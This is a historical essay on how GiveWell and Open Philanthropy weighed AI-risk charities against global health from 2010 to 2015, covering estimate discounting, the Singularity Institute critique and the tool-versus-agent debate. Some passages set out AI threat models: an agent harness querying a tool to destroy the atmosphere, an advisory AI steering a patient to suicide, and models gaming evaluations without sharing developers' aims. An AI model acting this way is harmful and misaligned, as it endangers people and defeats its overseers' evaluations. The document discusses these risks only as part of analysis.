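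GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) gives examples of the reasoning that Holden Karnofsky opposed. In 2010 William MacAskill (then Will Crouch) had argued that the charity Deworm the World was worth recommending even if it wasted the 26% of its budget that did not go directly to deworming programmes, because the cost per DALY would rise only from $3.40 to $4.60. This allowance for waste was far smaller than the error in the $3.40 figure, which came from the World Bank-backed estimate that GiveWell soon found to be wrong by a factor of 96. Karnofsky also had in mind people who thought that "any imaginable probability of success" made charities working to prevent human extinction the best ones to support.

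### Three reviews against two hundred

Karnofsky's main example was a choice between two restaurants. A new one has three reviews on Yelp, averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200, averaging 4.75. Three perfect reviews could easily be luck, but anyone who took the averages literally would still choose the new restaurant.

Yelp did not disclose how it dealt with this, but the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate published its formula. It gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 and averaged them with the real ones. That formula gives the new restaurant a score of (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97 and the older one (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) / 210 = 4.70. BeerAdvocate did not explain why it used ten imaginary reviews instead of one or 100. The number hardly matters for these restaurants, because even one imaginary review would put the older restaurant ahead.

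Estimates for charities are harder to adjust because nobody knows the average. A donor could compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charitable spending, but has no reliable average for any of these groups. Donors also have no count of reviews to show how far to trust an estimate.

### Amodei's rule

GiveWell asked Amodei, whom Karnofsky later consulted about SENS, to work out the adjustment for a simple case. The donor's prior (what they believed before seeing the estimate) follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and so does the error in the estimate. The adjusted value is then the average of the two, weighted by the inverse of their variances, where the variance is the square of the standard deviation:

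adjusted value = (prior mean / prior variance + estimate / error variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)

Karnofsky used a scale on which the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An average charity scores 0, and one that beats about 84% of the others scores 1. The rule then simplifies to the estimate divided by (1 + error²). For an estimate of 10, it gives these results:

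| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

Karnofsky thought very rough estimates belonged in the last row, where the error is as large as the estimate and the true value could easily be zero. For a claim of *X* with an error of *X*,

adjusted value = *X* / (*X*² + 1)

Under Amodei's rule, a claim of 1 is valued at 0.5, a claim of 10 at about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 at about 0.001, so bigger claims count for less. This was Karnofsky's answer to Pascal's mugging. A donor who merely assumed a 99.99% chance that the estimate was worthless would still value a claim of one million at 100, while under Amodei's rule it is worth one millionth.

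Large claims shrink in this way only because the error grows with the claim. If the error stayed at 10, the adjusted value would be *X*/101 and would keep rising. Karnofsky defended this assumption in a follow-up that GiveWell published in November 2011. The assumption means that every rough estimate has the same 16% chance of describing a charity that is really average or worse. One commenter called this bizarre and objected that the prior already accounts for suspicion of high claims, so a growing error counts it twice. The objection is strong if a donor applies the formula mechanically. Still, a very high figure can be a sign of a mistake, as it was with deworming.

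The follow-up also shows that agreement among independent estimates can make a high claim more credible. If *K* independent estimates agree on *X*, and each is as rough as the first, the adjusted value is *KX* / (*K* + *X*²). Its maximum is 0.5 with one estimate, 1 with four and 5 with 100. Karnofsky concluded that where information is poor, donors gain more by checking a charity from many angles than by looking for a higher number. He warned that separate cost-effectiveness estimates are seldom independent because they often share data and simplifications. The forum estimates for AI risk all assumed that paying for safety work would make a catastrophe less likely, so their agreement on low costs per life was weak evidence.

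### Does the shape of the prior matter?

Yudkowsky objected to the example with an error of 1. In the comments on GiveWell's LessWrong copy of the post, he pointed out that the prior and the estimate hardly overlap. The adjusted value of 5 is five standard deviations from both. If the prior and the error were right, an estimate of 10 or more would occur about once in a trillion times, so anyone who got one should suspect a mistake in their assumptions instead of taking the midpoint. He was right about that example, though another commenter took it only as an illustration of the rule. The estimates for AI risk are much more like an estimate of 10 with an error of 10, which is not surprising at all.

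Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with the Singularity Institute, objected to the bell curve itself. In a comment on GiveWell's follow-up, he wrote that the curve would give successes as large as the eradication of smallpox a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so low that someone who believed it would have to conclude that the eradication was a hoax.

Shulman also derived what he called a "Charity Doomsday Argument" from the prior. If humanity can have a long and prosperous future, some ways of averting catastrophes, such as tracking asteroids, must do an enormous amount of good per dollar. Under the prior, almost certainly no charity can do that much good. It follows that humanity almost certainly can't have such a future, which is an absurd conclusion to draw from an assumption about charities.

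Both problems are milder with a log-normal prior, in which the bell curve describes factors of ten instead of amounts. Karnofsky replied that his argument did not depend on a normal distribution and would also work with a log-normal one. Donors should still discount rough estimates under a log-normal prior, but the change greatly affects how AI risk compares with global health.

The following example is this report's own, not GiveWell's. Salamon's figure made AI risk about 8,000 times as cost-effective as the best health charity, the benchmark here. Suppose a donor's prior for AI risk has its median at the benchmark and a standard deviation of one factor of ten. The donor then sees a roughly two-thirds chance that the true value is between a tenth of the benchmark and ten times the benchmark. Salamon's figure is 3.9 factors of ten above the benchmark. If the error in the estimate is also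 one factor of ten, the rule halves the 3.9 to 1.95, or 89 times the benchmark. If the error is two factors of ten, the rule divides the 3.9 by five, which leaves about 6 times the benchmark. If the benchmark charity saves a life for $1,000, these results imply about $11 and $166 per life.

With this prior, the median never drops below the benchmark, however large the error, because the adjustment can only pull the claim towards the prior. The average is higher than the median because a small chance of a very good outcome raises it.

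That prior is generous, since a donor who holds it expects an unproven approach to do about as well as the best health charity GiveWell had found. The last two columns of the table show the results if the donor's median was a hundredth of the benchmark. All results are multiples of the benchmark.

| Error in the estimate | Prior at the benchmark: median | Prior at the benchmark: average | Prior at a hundredth: median | Prior at a hundredth: average |
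|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor of ten | 89 | 337 | 9 | 34 |
| Two factors of ten | 6 | 50 | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| Three factors of ten | 2.5 | 27 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

A donor who maximises expected value should compare the averages, which are higher for AI risk in five of the six cases. Health charities have the higher average only if the donor both starts from the lower prior and thinks the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Neither belief is unreasonable. Karnofsky's method can therefore justify choosing health charities, but only with assumptions that do not come from his formulas.

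### MIRI's reply in 2013

In March 2013 MIRI paid for a long reply on LessWrong. Its author accepted that rough estimates need adjusting and gave an example. In it, a charity has a 49.99% chance of achieving nothing, a 50% chance of achieving one unit of good and a 0.01% chance of achieving 100. An analyst who is right half the time, and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random, reports that the answer is 100. The report makes 100 about four times as likely as before, but raises the expected value only from 0.51 to 0.54.

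The author argued that this kind of adjustment could defeat the case for work on AI risk only with an extreme prior. Suppose Salamon's figure is either right or worth nothing. The author rounded its advantage over global health to a factor of 10,000, so even counting only people alive now, work on AI risk is the better choice unless the figure has less than one chance in 10,000 of being right. Seeing many ordinary charities fall short would not justify such confidence, just as seeing a million white swans in the northern hemisphere would not justify putting the odds of a different colour in the southern hemisphere at one in a million.

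The author also tried a prior with a fatter tail, in which a project has one chance in 1,000 of saving at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one chance in a million of saving at least 100,000. Searching for such a rare project could still be worthwhile because a donor could quickly rule out most of a million projects. If the donor could narrow them down to 100 that included one saving 100,000 lives, choosing among those at random would save at least 1,000 lives on average.

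The threshold of one in 10,000 is less demanding than it looks, because a donor can think it quite likely that AI is dangerous and that research will help, but still doubt that an extra dollar makes the difference Salamon claimed. The author's version also counts a failed project as worth nothing, when it might do harm. Still, the reply shows that a donor cannot dismiss AI risk just by calling the estimate rough.

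Karnofsky answered that he had never thought the adjustment ruled out all charities working on extinction. He said he had rejected those that gave no strong reason to think they could make a difference and argued instead that even a tiny chance would be enough. The 2011 post does criticize that argument, but its formula applies more broadly. It gives almost no value to any large claim whose error is equally large, whatever argument supports it.

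He also denied that his prior made any particular event extremely unlikely. The prior described how good one action was compared with others, and saving a life through a health charity might also have a small chance of an enormous indirect benefit. He added that good evidence can overcome a very low probability. People rarely misreport a number they have just drawn, so if someone draws a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ and announces it, listeners will probably believe it, although they had given that number almost no chance. Salamon's estimate was much weaker evidence, as she had warned.

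Yudkowsky also rejected arguments from tiny probabilities, but he did not think the case for AI risk needed them. He wrote in his 2011 comments that any plan for the world's philanthropy was "just stupid" if it did not spend $10 million a year on Friendly AI, about 16 times the Institute's income in 2009.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the option with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their illustration, quoted in *Optimizer's curse* on the EA Forum, has three options that are all worth zero, with unbiased estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options it would average 1.54, and with 100 it would average 2.51. Smith and Winkler later corrected some other numbers in the paper, which had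 come from a faulty simulation, but the general result stands.

This matters for anyone who searches the whole world for the best cause. The cause that ranks first may be excellent, or its estimate may have erred upward the most. Luck plays a larger part when the list is longer and the estimates are rougher. Smith and Winkler's remedy is the same kind of Bayesian adjustment as Amodei's. If all the estimates start from the same prior, the adjustment lowers the high scores but can change the ranking only when some estimates are rougher than others. On Karnofsky's scale, an estimate of 2 with an error of 0.5 becomes 1.6, while an estimate of 10 with an error of 3 becomes 1.

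Muehlhauser brought the idea to LessWrong in September 2011, a month after Karnofsky's post, with *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. He called the Bayesian solution straightforward. A former GiveWell analyst who had been responsible for its main cost-effectiveness models disagrees in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. The analyst argues that the solution works for an organisation with many past estimates and careful measurements of what happened afterwards, but that effective altruists seldom have either. To illustrate what they do instead, the analyst imagines guessing the chance that someone will build a working computer copy of a human brain within their lifetime. The first guess is one in 10,000, the second is one in 100, and the analyst settles on one in 1,000 as a compromise.

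The analyst also doubts that Karnofsky's own practice was Bayesian. Karnofsky had written that a prior he could write down would leave out much of what he knew, so he preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it. The analyst argues that anyone who really has a prior can draw it and do the calculation. This is a fair point about terminology. It does not undermine Karnofsky's practical advice, but it means he cannot use his formulas to show that his intuitive discounts were the right size.

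GiveWell now makes most of its adjustments to individual inputs rather than to the final result. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in 2023, gives deworming as an example. A long-term study had found that treated children earned 10% more a year as adults, and GiveWell reduces this effect by 87%, to about 1.3%. The critic Noah Haber had proposed that GiveWell rank programmes by a pessimistic estimate, such as the 20th percentile of the possible results. GiveWell declined because this would penalise the same uncertainty twice. MIRI's reply to Karnofsky had similarly objected that whoever produced an estimate might already have allowed for their own doubts.

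GiveWell acknowledges that it cannot tell whether 87% is the right reduction, because nobody observes the true effect. A donor to AI safety would have had to guess both the effect and the discount.

A commenter on the EA Forum version of *How we plan to approach uncertainty in our cost-effectiveness models* thought the optimiser's curse would do little harm to rankings if the true differences between programmes had a fatter tail than the errors. For AI risk, the errors could be at least as extreme as the differences, because guesses about how much research the problem needs could differ by a factor of a million.

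### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

By 2014 Karnofsky had acknowledged shortcomings in his earlier formal defence of discounting uncertain estimates. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) makes the case again, mostly without formulas. In sequence thinking, people put every consideration into one chain of estimates and accept the answer. In cluster thinking, they look at a decision from several separate perspectives and limit how much any uncertain one can count. They then give a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as good.

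Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one doing research to make space colonisation more likely. His imaginary sequence thinker cuts the vaccine estimate by 50% twice, which leaves a quarter of it. The same person cuts the space estimate by 95% for speculative inputs, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for the poor track record of such charities. These cuts leave

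0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1/8,000

of the original figure. The space charity still wins, because the number of future lives is so large. If Salamon's estimate and GiveWell's estimate for VillageReach went through the same cuts, AI risk would still come out four times as cost-effective. A cluster thinker would count the surviving advantage as one point for the speculative charity, and count the better evidence, organisation and track record as several points for the other.

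Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for final choices partly because a single bad input can ruin a chain of estimates. He cites Robin Hanson's argument for signing up for cryonics, which multiplies ten probabilities of 50–80%. If one of them should have been one in 100,000, or if Hanson left out an unlikely condition, the result would be far too high. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasters tend to combine several models, and that when one model's result differs from the rest by a factor of ten billion, the most likely cause is a programming error.

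Cluster thinking also has drawbacks. Karnofsky admits that it can give the judgment "Charity A seems like the better organization" as much weight as a claim that the other charity's goal is 200 billion times as important. Because the weights are mostly intuitive, outsiders can't easily check them, and two people with the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions without either making an identifiable mistake. He also accepts that a preference for normal-seeming conclusions can encourage people to conform to bad beliefs.

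For these reasons he thought the world needed more sequence thinking, which is better at producing new ideas and exposing them to criticism. He advised people who wanted to change his mind to make their arguments less uncertain, because showing that an argument had no obvious flaw was not enough. He had sometimes underestimated how much work lay behind arguments that at first looked naive. His examples included effective altruists' views on which global catastrophic risks were most worrying, which he now regarded as extremely important.

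## GiveWell's assessment of the Singularity Institute, 2010 to 2014

In 2010 the Singularity Institute was the obvious candidate for donors who wanted to reduce AI risk, and GiveWell's readers kept asking about it. Karnofsky answered in June, in the GiveWell blog post where he and Beckstead went on to debate small probabilities. He thought AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits, but did not consider the Institute a strong giving opportunity. He said he knew the subject only from two blogs and a conversation with Vassar, the Institute's president, and that he meant to learn more. He held the same view a year and a half later.

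### Did the Institute need more money?

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's programme for visiting fellows. According to Karnofsky's notes, the Institute spent about $500,000 a year and had no immediate plans for more funding. A team to build Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but the Institute was still laying the groundwork. Karnofsky concluded that it wasn't yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors. He was unsure whether, in stockbrokers' terms, it was a "hold" or a "sell" for existing donors.

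Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve if the Institute has no plans for it. In 2009 she had told a donor that the Institute was short of money, so its staff seem to have disagreed, or its position had changed.

Someone from the Institute later complained on LessWrong that Murray did not understand its plans or finances, and that it was a lie to call the notes an interview with the Institute. Karnofsky replied that Vassar had arranged the meeting, and that Murray, Vassar and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, had all sent corrections to the notes. The complainant, who had not known this, thanked him. Karnofsky offered a new discussion about funding. In January 2012 he reported that the Institute's representatives now implied it could use more money, but had shown no interest in explaining how.

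Murray's answer also matches the view of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, one of the Institute's donors. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a phone call followed by a month of emails, Tallinn said the Institute seemed to have enough funding for what it was doing. He wanted it to scale up its search for ways to make AI safe.

Karnofsky had asked Murray for evidence that the Institute had the right people, and suggested that anyone with rare insights into AI should be able to sell a speech recognition or translation program. Murray's side answered that publishing knowledge useful for building AI could be dangerous. Tallinn, who put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster in double digits, compared Karnofsky's request to demanding that a cure for a terminal disease also have some other use. Both answers make sense to someone who already accepts the Institute's view of AI, but they gave an outsider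 no way to tell a capable team from an incapable one.

Amodei, who joined the call, had a different worry. Tallinn had compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought the bomb might not exist or might look very different from what people expected, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off.

### The three objections of 2012

By May 2012 GiveWell Labs was considering charities of every kind, so Karnofsky could no longer say the Institute was outside GiveWell's scope. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the Institute. His colleagues agreed with the decision, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments.

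His first objection was that a "Friendly" AI would still be extremely dangerous. He imagined that the Institute had designed an immensely powerful system and written a proof that its goals were safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof. He put the chance of a disaster at over 90% if the Institute then switched the system on. The proof might contain a mistake or define safety wrongly, or the system might have a faulty picture of the world that nobody noticed until the system had begun changing things. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

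Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would calculate the best action in the same way but then carry it out. He thought programmers could nearly always replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report the best action. A very capable tool could then help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the Institute's earlier theory unnecessary.

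Karnofsky had raised this idea with Tallinn the year before. Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a simple "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best next step and then took that step. His example was a master program that queried the system for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that a powerful tool would be very dangerous, but mainly because its owner might use it to seize power. He added that a greedy owner would ignore research on Friendly AI anyway.

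The third objection was that the Institute's scenario was too specific. The scenario required a sudden jump to a system better than people at everything, although specialised programs were already overtaking people in one field after another. Those programs might change the world, or the study of AI, so much that nobody would need the Institute's theory. Karnofsky thought there was an over 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

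### Why the direction of the effect matters most

These two probabilities are not enough to rule out a donation. Suppose the theory has a 10% chance of being relevant and, if it is, a 10% chance of working. Suppose also that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone without it, and that the Institute has only a 1% chance of producing it. The expected benefit is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 7 billion = 70,000 lives

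At $1,000 a life, that would justify spending $70 million, or about 130 times the Institute's budget for 2009.

Karnofsky thought the Institute's work would most likely have no effect. If it did affect the risk of extinction, he thought it would increase that risk, because the work encouraged people to build agents instead of tools.

Suppose a research programme has a 1% chance of changing the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If the change is 60% likely to be a reduction and 40% likely to be an increase, the programme saves 0.01 × (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.01 × 7 billion = 140,000 lives in expectation. If those odds are reversed, the expected result is a loss of 140,000 lives. Using Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives instead of seven billion changes the result to a gain or loss of 200 billion. Higher stakes make it more important to know whether the programme raises or lowers the risk, but they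 don't make a harmful programme beneficial.

Supporters who argued that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation had left out the possibility that the Institute would do harm. But Karnofsky's evidence that it would was weak. He conceded that his objections were not a tight case, and said the Institute's own arguments were too vague to refute properly. Only one of his three objections, the one about tools, gave a reason to expect harm, while the other two suggested that the Institute's work was futile.

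He still called reducing the risk of global catastrophes, especially extinction, a relatively high-potential cause, and GiveWell Labs planned to investigate it. He objected to supporting an organisation merely because it was the only one working on a donor's favourite cause. He advised donors committed to reducing existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds donations until the donor recommends a charity. He thought withholding money from the Institute would even help its mission, by giving the Institute a reason to improve.

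### Doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky judged the staff as well as the argument, because the Institute was not repeating something that had worked before. He had read most of its output without finding a clear answer to any of his three objections. Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported the Institute, but Karnofsky had seen neither endorse its specific views, and he suspected from their talks that they disagreed with those views. The staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw few achievements to support this. They also spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training instead of AI.

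Karnofsky also raised the 2009 theft of $118,803 from the Institute, whose budget that year was $541,080. He thought the loss of 22% of the budget suggested a serious failure in hiring or financial controls, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation.

Muehlhauser (2012), who had become executive director in November 2011, agreed with much of this. He dated the theft to 2010 and said the Institute had monitored its money so little that it did not notice at first. It had since won court judgments to recover much of the money, and three or four people now checked the accounts regularly. In the comments on his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, someone from the Institute explained that the board had expected donors to punish the Institute for reporting the theft, but reported it anyway, partly because such thieves often move through many charities before one prosecutes.

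Muehlhauser's list of improvements since September 2011 shows how basic the problems had been. The Institute now had a working donor database, a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and records of what its main projects cost. It expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He claimed only that it was reaching a basic level of competence. When he started there as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate.

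Yudkowsky wrote that these changes could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that most of them cost very little and came straight out of *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. Yudkowsky then explained that he had meant only that donations had kept the Institute going long enough to find and hire Muehlhauser. That is a reasonable argument against cutting off all funding, which Karnofsky had not recommended. The reforms had also begun months before Karnofsky's critique, so it can't have prompted most of them.

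### The replies

In his point-by-point reply, Muehlhauser accepted that Friendly AI was very hard, and argued that the first objection therefore depended on the second. If tools were not much safer than agents, a small chance of making an agent safe was still worth having. Yudkowsky challenged the 90% figure. He argued that human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked what Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 careful experts would all miss. Karnofsky's reason was that people seldom get something this complex right without testing it, not that he had a specific flaw in mind. This is sensible, but it doesn't lead to any particular number.

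Most of Yudkowsky's reply was about tools. He argued that an AI good enough to give superhuman advice could do harm through the advice alone. Asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, it might tell the patient that death is certain and very near. The patient would then commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost and make the prediction true. If the AI recommended a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people might have to trust it without being able to check the claim. He also argued that designing such a tool would take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent, so the Institute's work would not be wasted.

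Yudkowsky also disputed that software naturally gives advice. Cars apply stability control and trading programs buy shares without asking anyone, because waiting for a person would take too long. Muehlhauser added that developers had strong economic incentives to build agents. Even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

Karnofsky pointed out in the comments that ordinary developers already make complicated programs understandable through good displays. Yudkowsky answered by citing the winning entry in a contest to predict how Netflix customers would rate films. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to explain its predictions. Karnofsky guessed that its builders could see why it made the predictions it did.

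On the third objection, Muehlhauser said that the Institute did not depend on one scenario. It wanted a team of experts who could judge, among other things, which research would stay relevant as AI changed. Karnofsky accepted that his objection was weaker against this broader mission, but thought a broader mission needed a better team, because donors can check whether a group with a narrow task is delivering but have to trust the judgement of a group that simply aims to reduce risks from AI. Karnofsky had enjoyed the Institute's essays, its conference and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, all of which Muehlhauser listed as achievements, but did not find them sufficient.

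They also disagreed about what to compare the Institute with. Muehlhauser argued that AI was the most important existential risk and that the Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute were the two groups working most directly on it. Karnofsky compared the Institute with every charity that asked for donations. He noticed that Muehlhauser's case for AI described how much good a solution would do, but not how likely a donor was to bring one about. I think Karnofsky was right, because ranking causes first and then picking the best charity in the top-ranked cause can lead a donor to fund a group that achieves nothing, when a good charity working on a smaller problem would have saved lives.

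### The objections after later progress

The second objection has held up worst. Early chatbots were close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, since a person typed a question and the program displayed an answer. Developers then connected the same models to software that carries out their suggestions, returns the results and prompts them for the next step, much like Tallinn's master program. AI agents now work alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Companies built these agents because they are useful, as Muehlhauser expected. The companies would very likely not have stopped at tools even if the Institute had said more about tools, which weakens Karnofsky's main reason for thinking its work would do harm. Karnofsky was right that AI would become useful for research before anyone had a theory of how to make it safe.

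Karnofsky's third objection predicted how AI would be developed better than it predicted the risks. Developers trained large models on examples and feedback instead of writing down a goal and proving it safe. They often used the same tests to judge whether a model was capable and whether it was helpful, as Karnofsky had predicted. But a model can learn to score well on such tests without sharing its developers' aims, the danger Christiano described in 2026. Whether an AI's goals match people's is therefore still an important question, although the Institute posed it in a way that has little to do with how companies build AI.

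The first objection remains untested, since nobody has switched on an all-powerful system relying only on a proof that it was safe. Developers can experiment on weaker systems, as Karnofsky wanted, and their methods for making models behave as intended are still imperfect. This somewhat supports his doubt that anyone could make such a system safe without experiments, but it doesn't support the 90% figure. He publicly revised several of his views on AI in 2016.

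### Global catastrophic or existential risks?

In 2013 the Institute, now called MIRI, turned towards mathematics. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that in October Muehlhauser told Karnofsky about the research workshops MIRI was organising and a new approach to probability and logic that had come out of one of them. Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky met again in January 2014 and discussed the wider cause of existential risk, as transcribed in *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014).

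Karnofsky preferred to speak of global catastrophic risks, and considered it too speculative to separate disasters that could kill everyone from those that could not. He drew a graph showing that human living standards and power over the environment stayed flat for most of history, then rose sharply after the Industrial Revolution. He said nobody fully understood why growth had taken off, so people could not be sure of restarting it after a disaster. Yudkowsky answered that a disaster with a 90% chance of permanently ending humanity's prospects was 90 times as important as one with a 1% chance.

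The median estimates in the 2008 Oxford survey gave AI and natural pandemics the same chance of killing a billion people, but gave AI 100 times the chance of causing extinction. Karnofsky's point about recovery narrows this gap but does not close it. If one in ten pandemics that killed a billion people left survivors who never recovered, the ratio would fall to about ten.

Part of the disagreement was about definitions, since Yudkowsky also counted a collapse with no recovery as an existential catastrophe. They differed more over what to do. Karnofsky thought that people who simply did good had a better record of improving the long-run future than people who tried to plan it, and he expected advanced AI to turn out well. Yudkowsky expected something without precedent, probably AI, to decide the outcome whether or not the world had become richer first.

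Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agreed that neglectedness matters when comparing causes. Karnofsky complained that people kept sending him Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* as proof that existential risk was the best cause, although the paper doesn't address how much others are already doing about it. Yudkowsky endorsed the complaint and said that at some level of spending on existential risk, the next dollar should go to the Against Malaria Foundation instead, and that AI research might run out of good uses for money at around $10 million a year.

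Karnofsky applied cluster thinking here too, giving competing views of the world roughly equal weight. Yudkowsky objected with a hypothetical lottery ticket that pays its buyer $1 but has a one in 100,000 chance of costing someone else $1 million. Each ticket causes $10 of expected harm for a $1 gain, yet people who gave little weight to unlikely outcomes, whatever their size, would keep buying them. Karnofsky replied, much as he had to Beckstead in 2010, that he would treat well-supported odds differently.

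Karnofsky admitted in emails a few weeks or months later (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, 2014) that GiveWell had been "somewhat tight-lipped and ambiguous" about the value of the far future. He said this was because his views were hard to convey, not for public relations. He had been clearer about money at the January meeting, when Yudkowsky asked how much he would need to control before trying to fund work on risks such as bioterrorism, nanotechnology and AI. Karnofsky answered that it was less than Good Ventures, the foundation GiveWell was advising, already had. He called existential risks a great opportunity and said, "There's not nearly enough funding there."

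## From comparison to grants: how funders took up AI risk

Karnofsky's team, GiveWell Labs, began its first investigation of AI as a cause in January 2014, the same month he told Yudkowsky that existential risks needed far more funding. GiveWell had announced Labs in September 2011, and it later became Open Philanthropy. Most of its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2016 it made AI risk a major priority. The documents explaining this decision compare AI with other causes but do not estimate how many lives a dollar would save.

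### Third on the shortlist

In June 2014 the team published its shortlist of catastrophes, Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. It first sets aside most natural dangers. If humanity had faced a 10% risk of extinction every 10,000 years, it would have had only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of lasting 300,000 years. Its survival suggests that natural risks are lower than that, but is no guide to the risks of new technologies. Among man-made dangers, philanthropists already gave tens of millions of dollars a year to nuclear security and hundreds of millions to climate change. That left biosecurity, research on geoengineering, and AI, in that order. Berger thought the chance of extreme harm from such risks in the next 50 to 100 years might be 1% or more.

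Global catastrophic risks as a group did well on importance and crowdedness but badly on tractability, because a donor would struggle to know whether a grant had reduced the risk. Berger expected to spend less on AI than on the other two. He would normally defer to expert opinion, and most academic AI researchers did not seem to regard powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk. But he had seen no rigorous public assessment by credible researchers explaining why not, and thought it might be worth paying for one.

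Karnofsky added a note saying he found the cause considerably more promising. He wrote that the stakes were large enough to justify work "even at a relatively low probability of having impact". The team was trying to find out whether researchers were inactive because they had good reason for confidence or because they had neglected the problem. He guessed that they had neglected it.

### Puerto Rico

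Between February and April 2014 the team interviewed the computer scientists Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. It then paused the investigation because the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run group in Boston led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, was planning a conference on the subject. The conference took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and two people attended for Open Philanthropy.

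An open letter followed, calling for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". The signatories included Russell, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three pioneers of deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data). The entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had taken part in the conference, then gave FLI $10 million for a research programme. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Musk advised, said most of the money would pay for technical work on AI (CSER 2015).

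In March 2015, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* called the conference a "major update". The conference had shown that a wide range of experts saw real risks in AI and thought useful preparatory research was possible. But biosecurity remained the top priority, and AI was in a second group with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and projects that addressed several risks at once, partly because Musk's gift might have left little for other donors to fund.

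The gift made the field more crowded. Spread over three years, $10 million would have roughly tripled annual spending from the $1.75 million that the two main groups spent in 2014. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, an extra dollar would then do about a third as much good. This change is small compared with the disagreements about AI risk itself, where estimates of what a dollar achieved differed by factors of thousands.

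### The 2015 report and grants

Open Philanthropy published its overview of the cause in August 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) discusses importance, neglectedness and tractability without scoring them.

In assessing the importance of AI risk, the report distinguishes losing control of an AI system from the deliberate use of AI for war or repression. Amodei, one of the advisers, suggested that the military risks might be among the most serious and least studied. The report also cites a survey in which many AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most jobs as well as a typical person within ten years. GiveWell had not vetted these forecasts and considered the subject highly uncertain, but it thought a plausible risk with extremely large stakes was worth preparing for.

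Low funding was the evidence that AI risk was neglected. MIRI's revenue was about $1.2 million in 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute's budget was about $1 million in 2013, and Musk was the only large donor listed.

Tractability was harder to judge, because researchers might solve the important problems later, once the risks were clearer, and make the early work redundant. One argument in the report for acting early was that FLI had received over 300 applications for nearly $100 million in total. These applications showed that researchers wanted funding, but not that their work would make a catastrophe less likely.

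GiveWell had wondered from the start why mainstream computer scientists said so little about the argument. The open letter only partly answered this, because the signatories might have agreed to its broad wording without accepting that people could lose control of AI. GiveWell argued that if they did accept this, the problem deserved more attention, and that if they had signed without thinking about it, experts were failing to examine the danger, which was also a reason to prepare. Because GiveWell drew the same conclusion from either reading, the letter was weak evidence for it. GiveWell's search for critics gave it a better reason. It had approached senior computer scientists and read an online debate about *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on how an AI much more capable than people might destroy them, and it found the arguments against preparing largely unconvincing.

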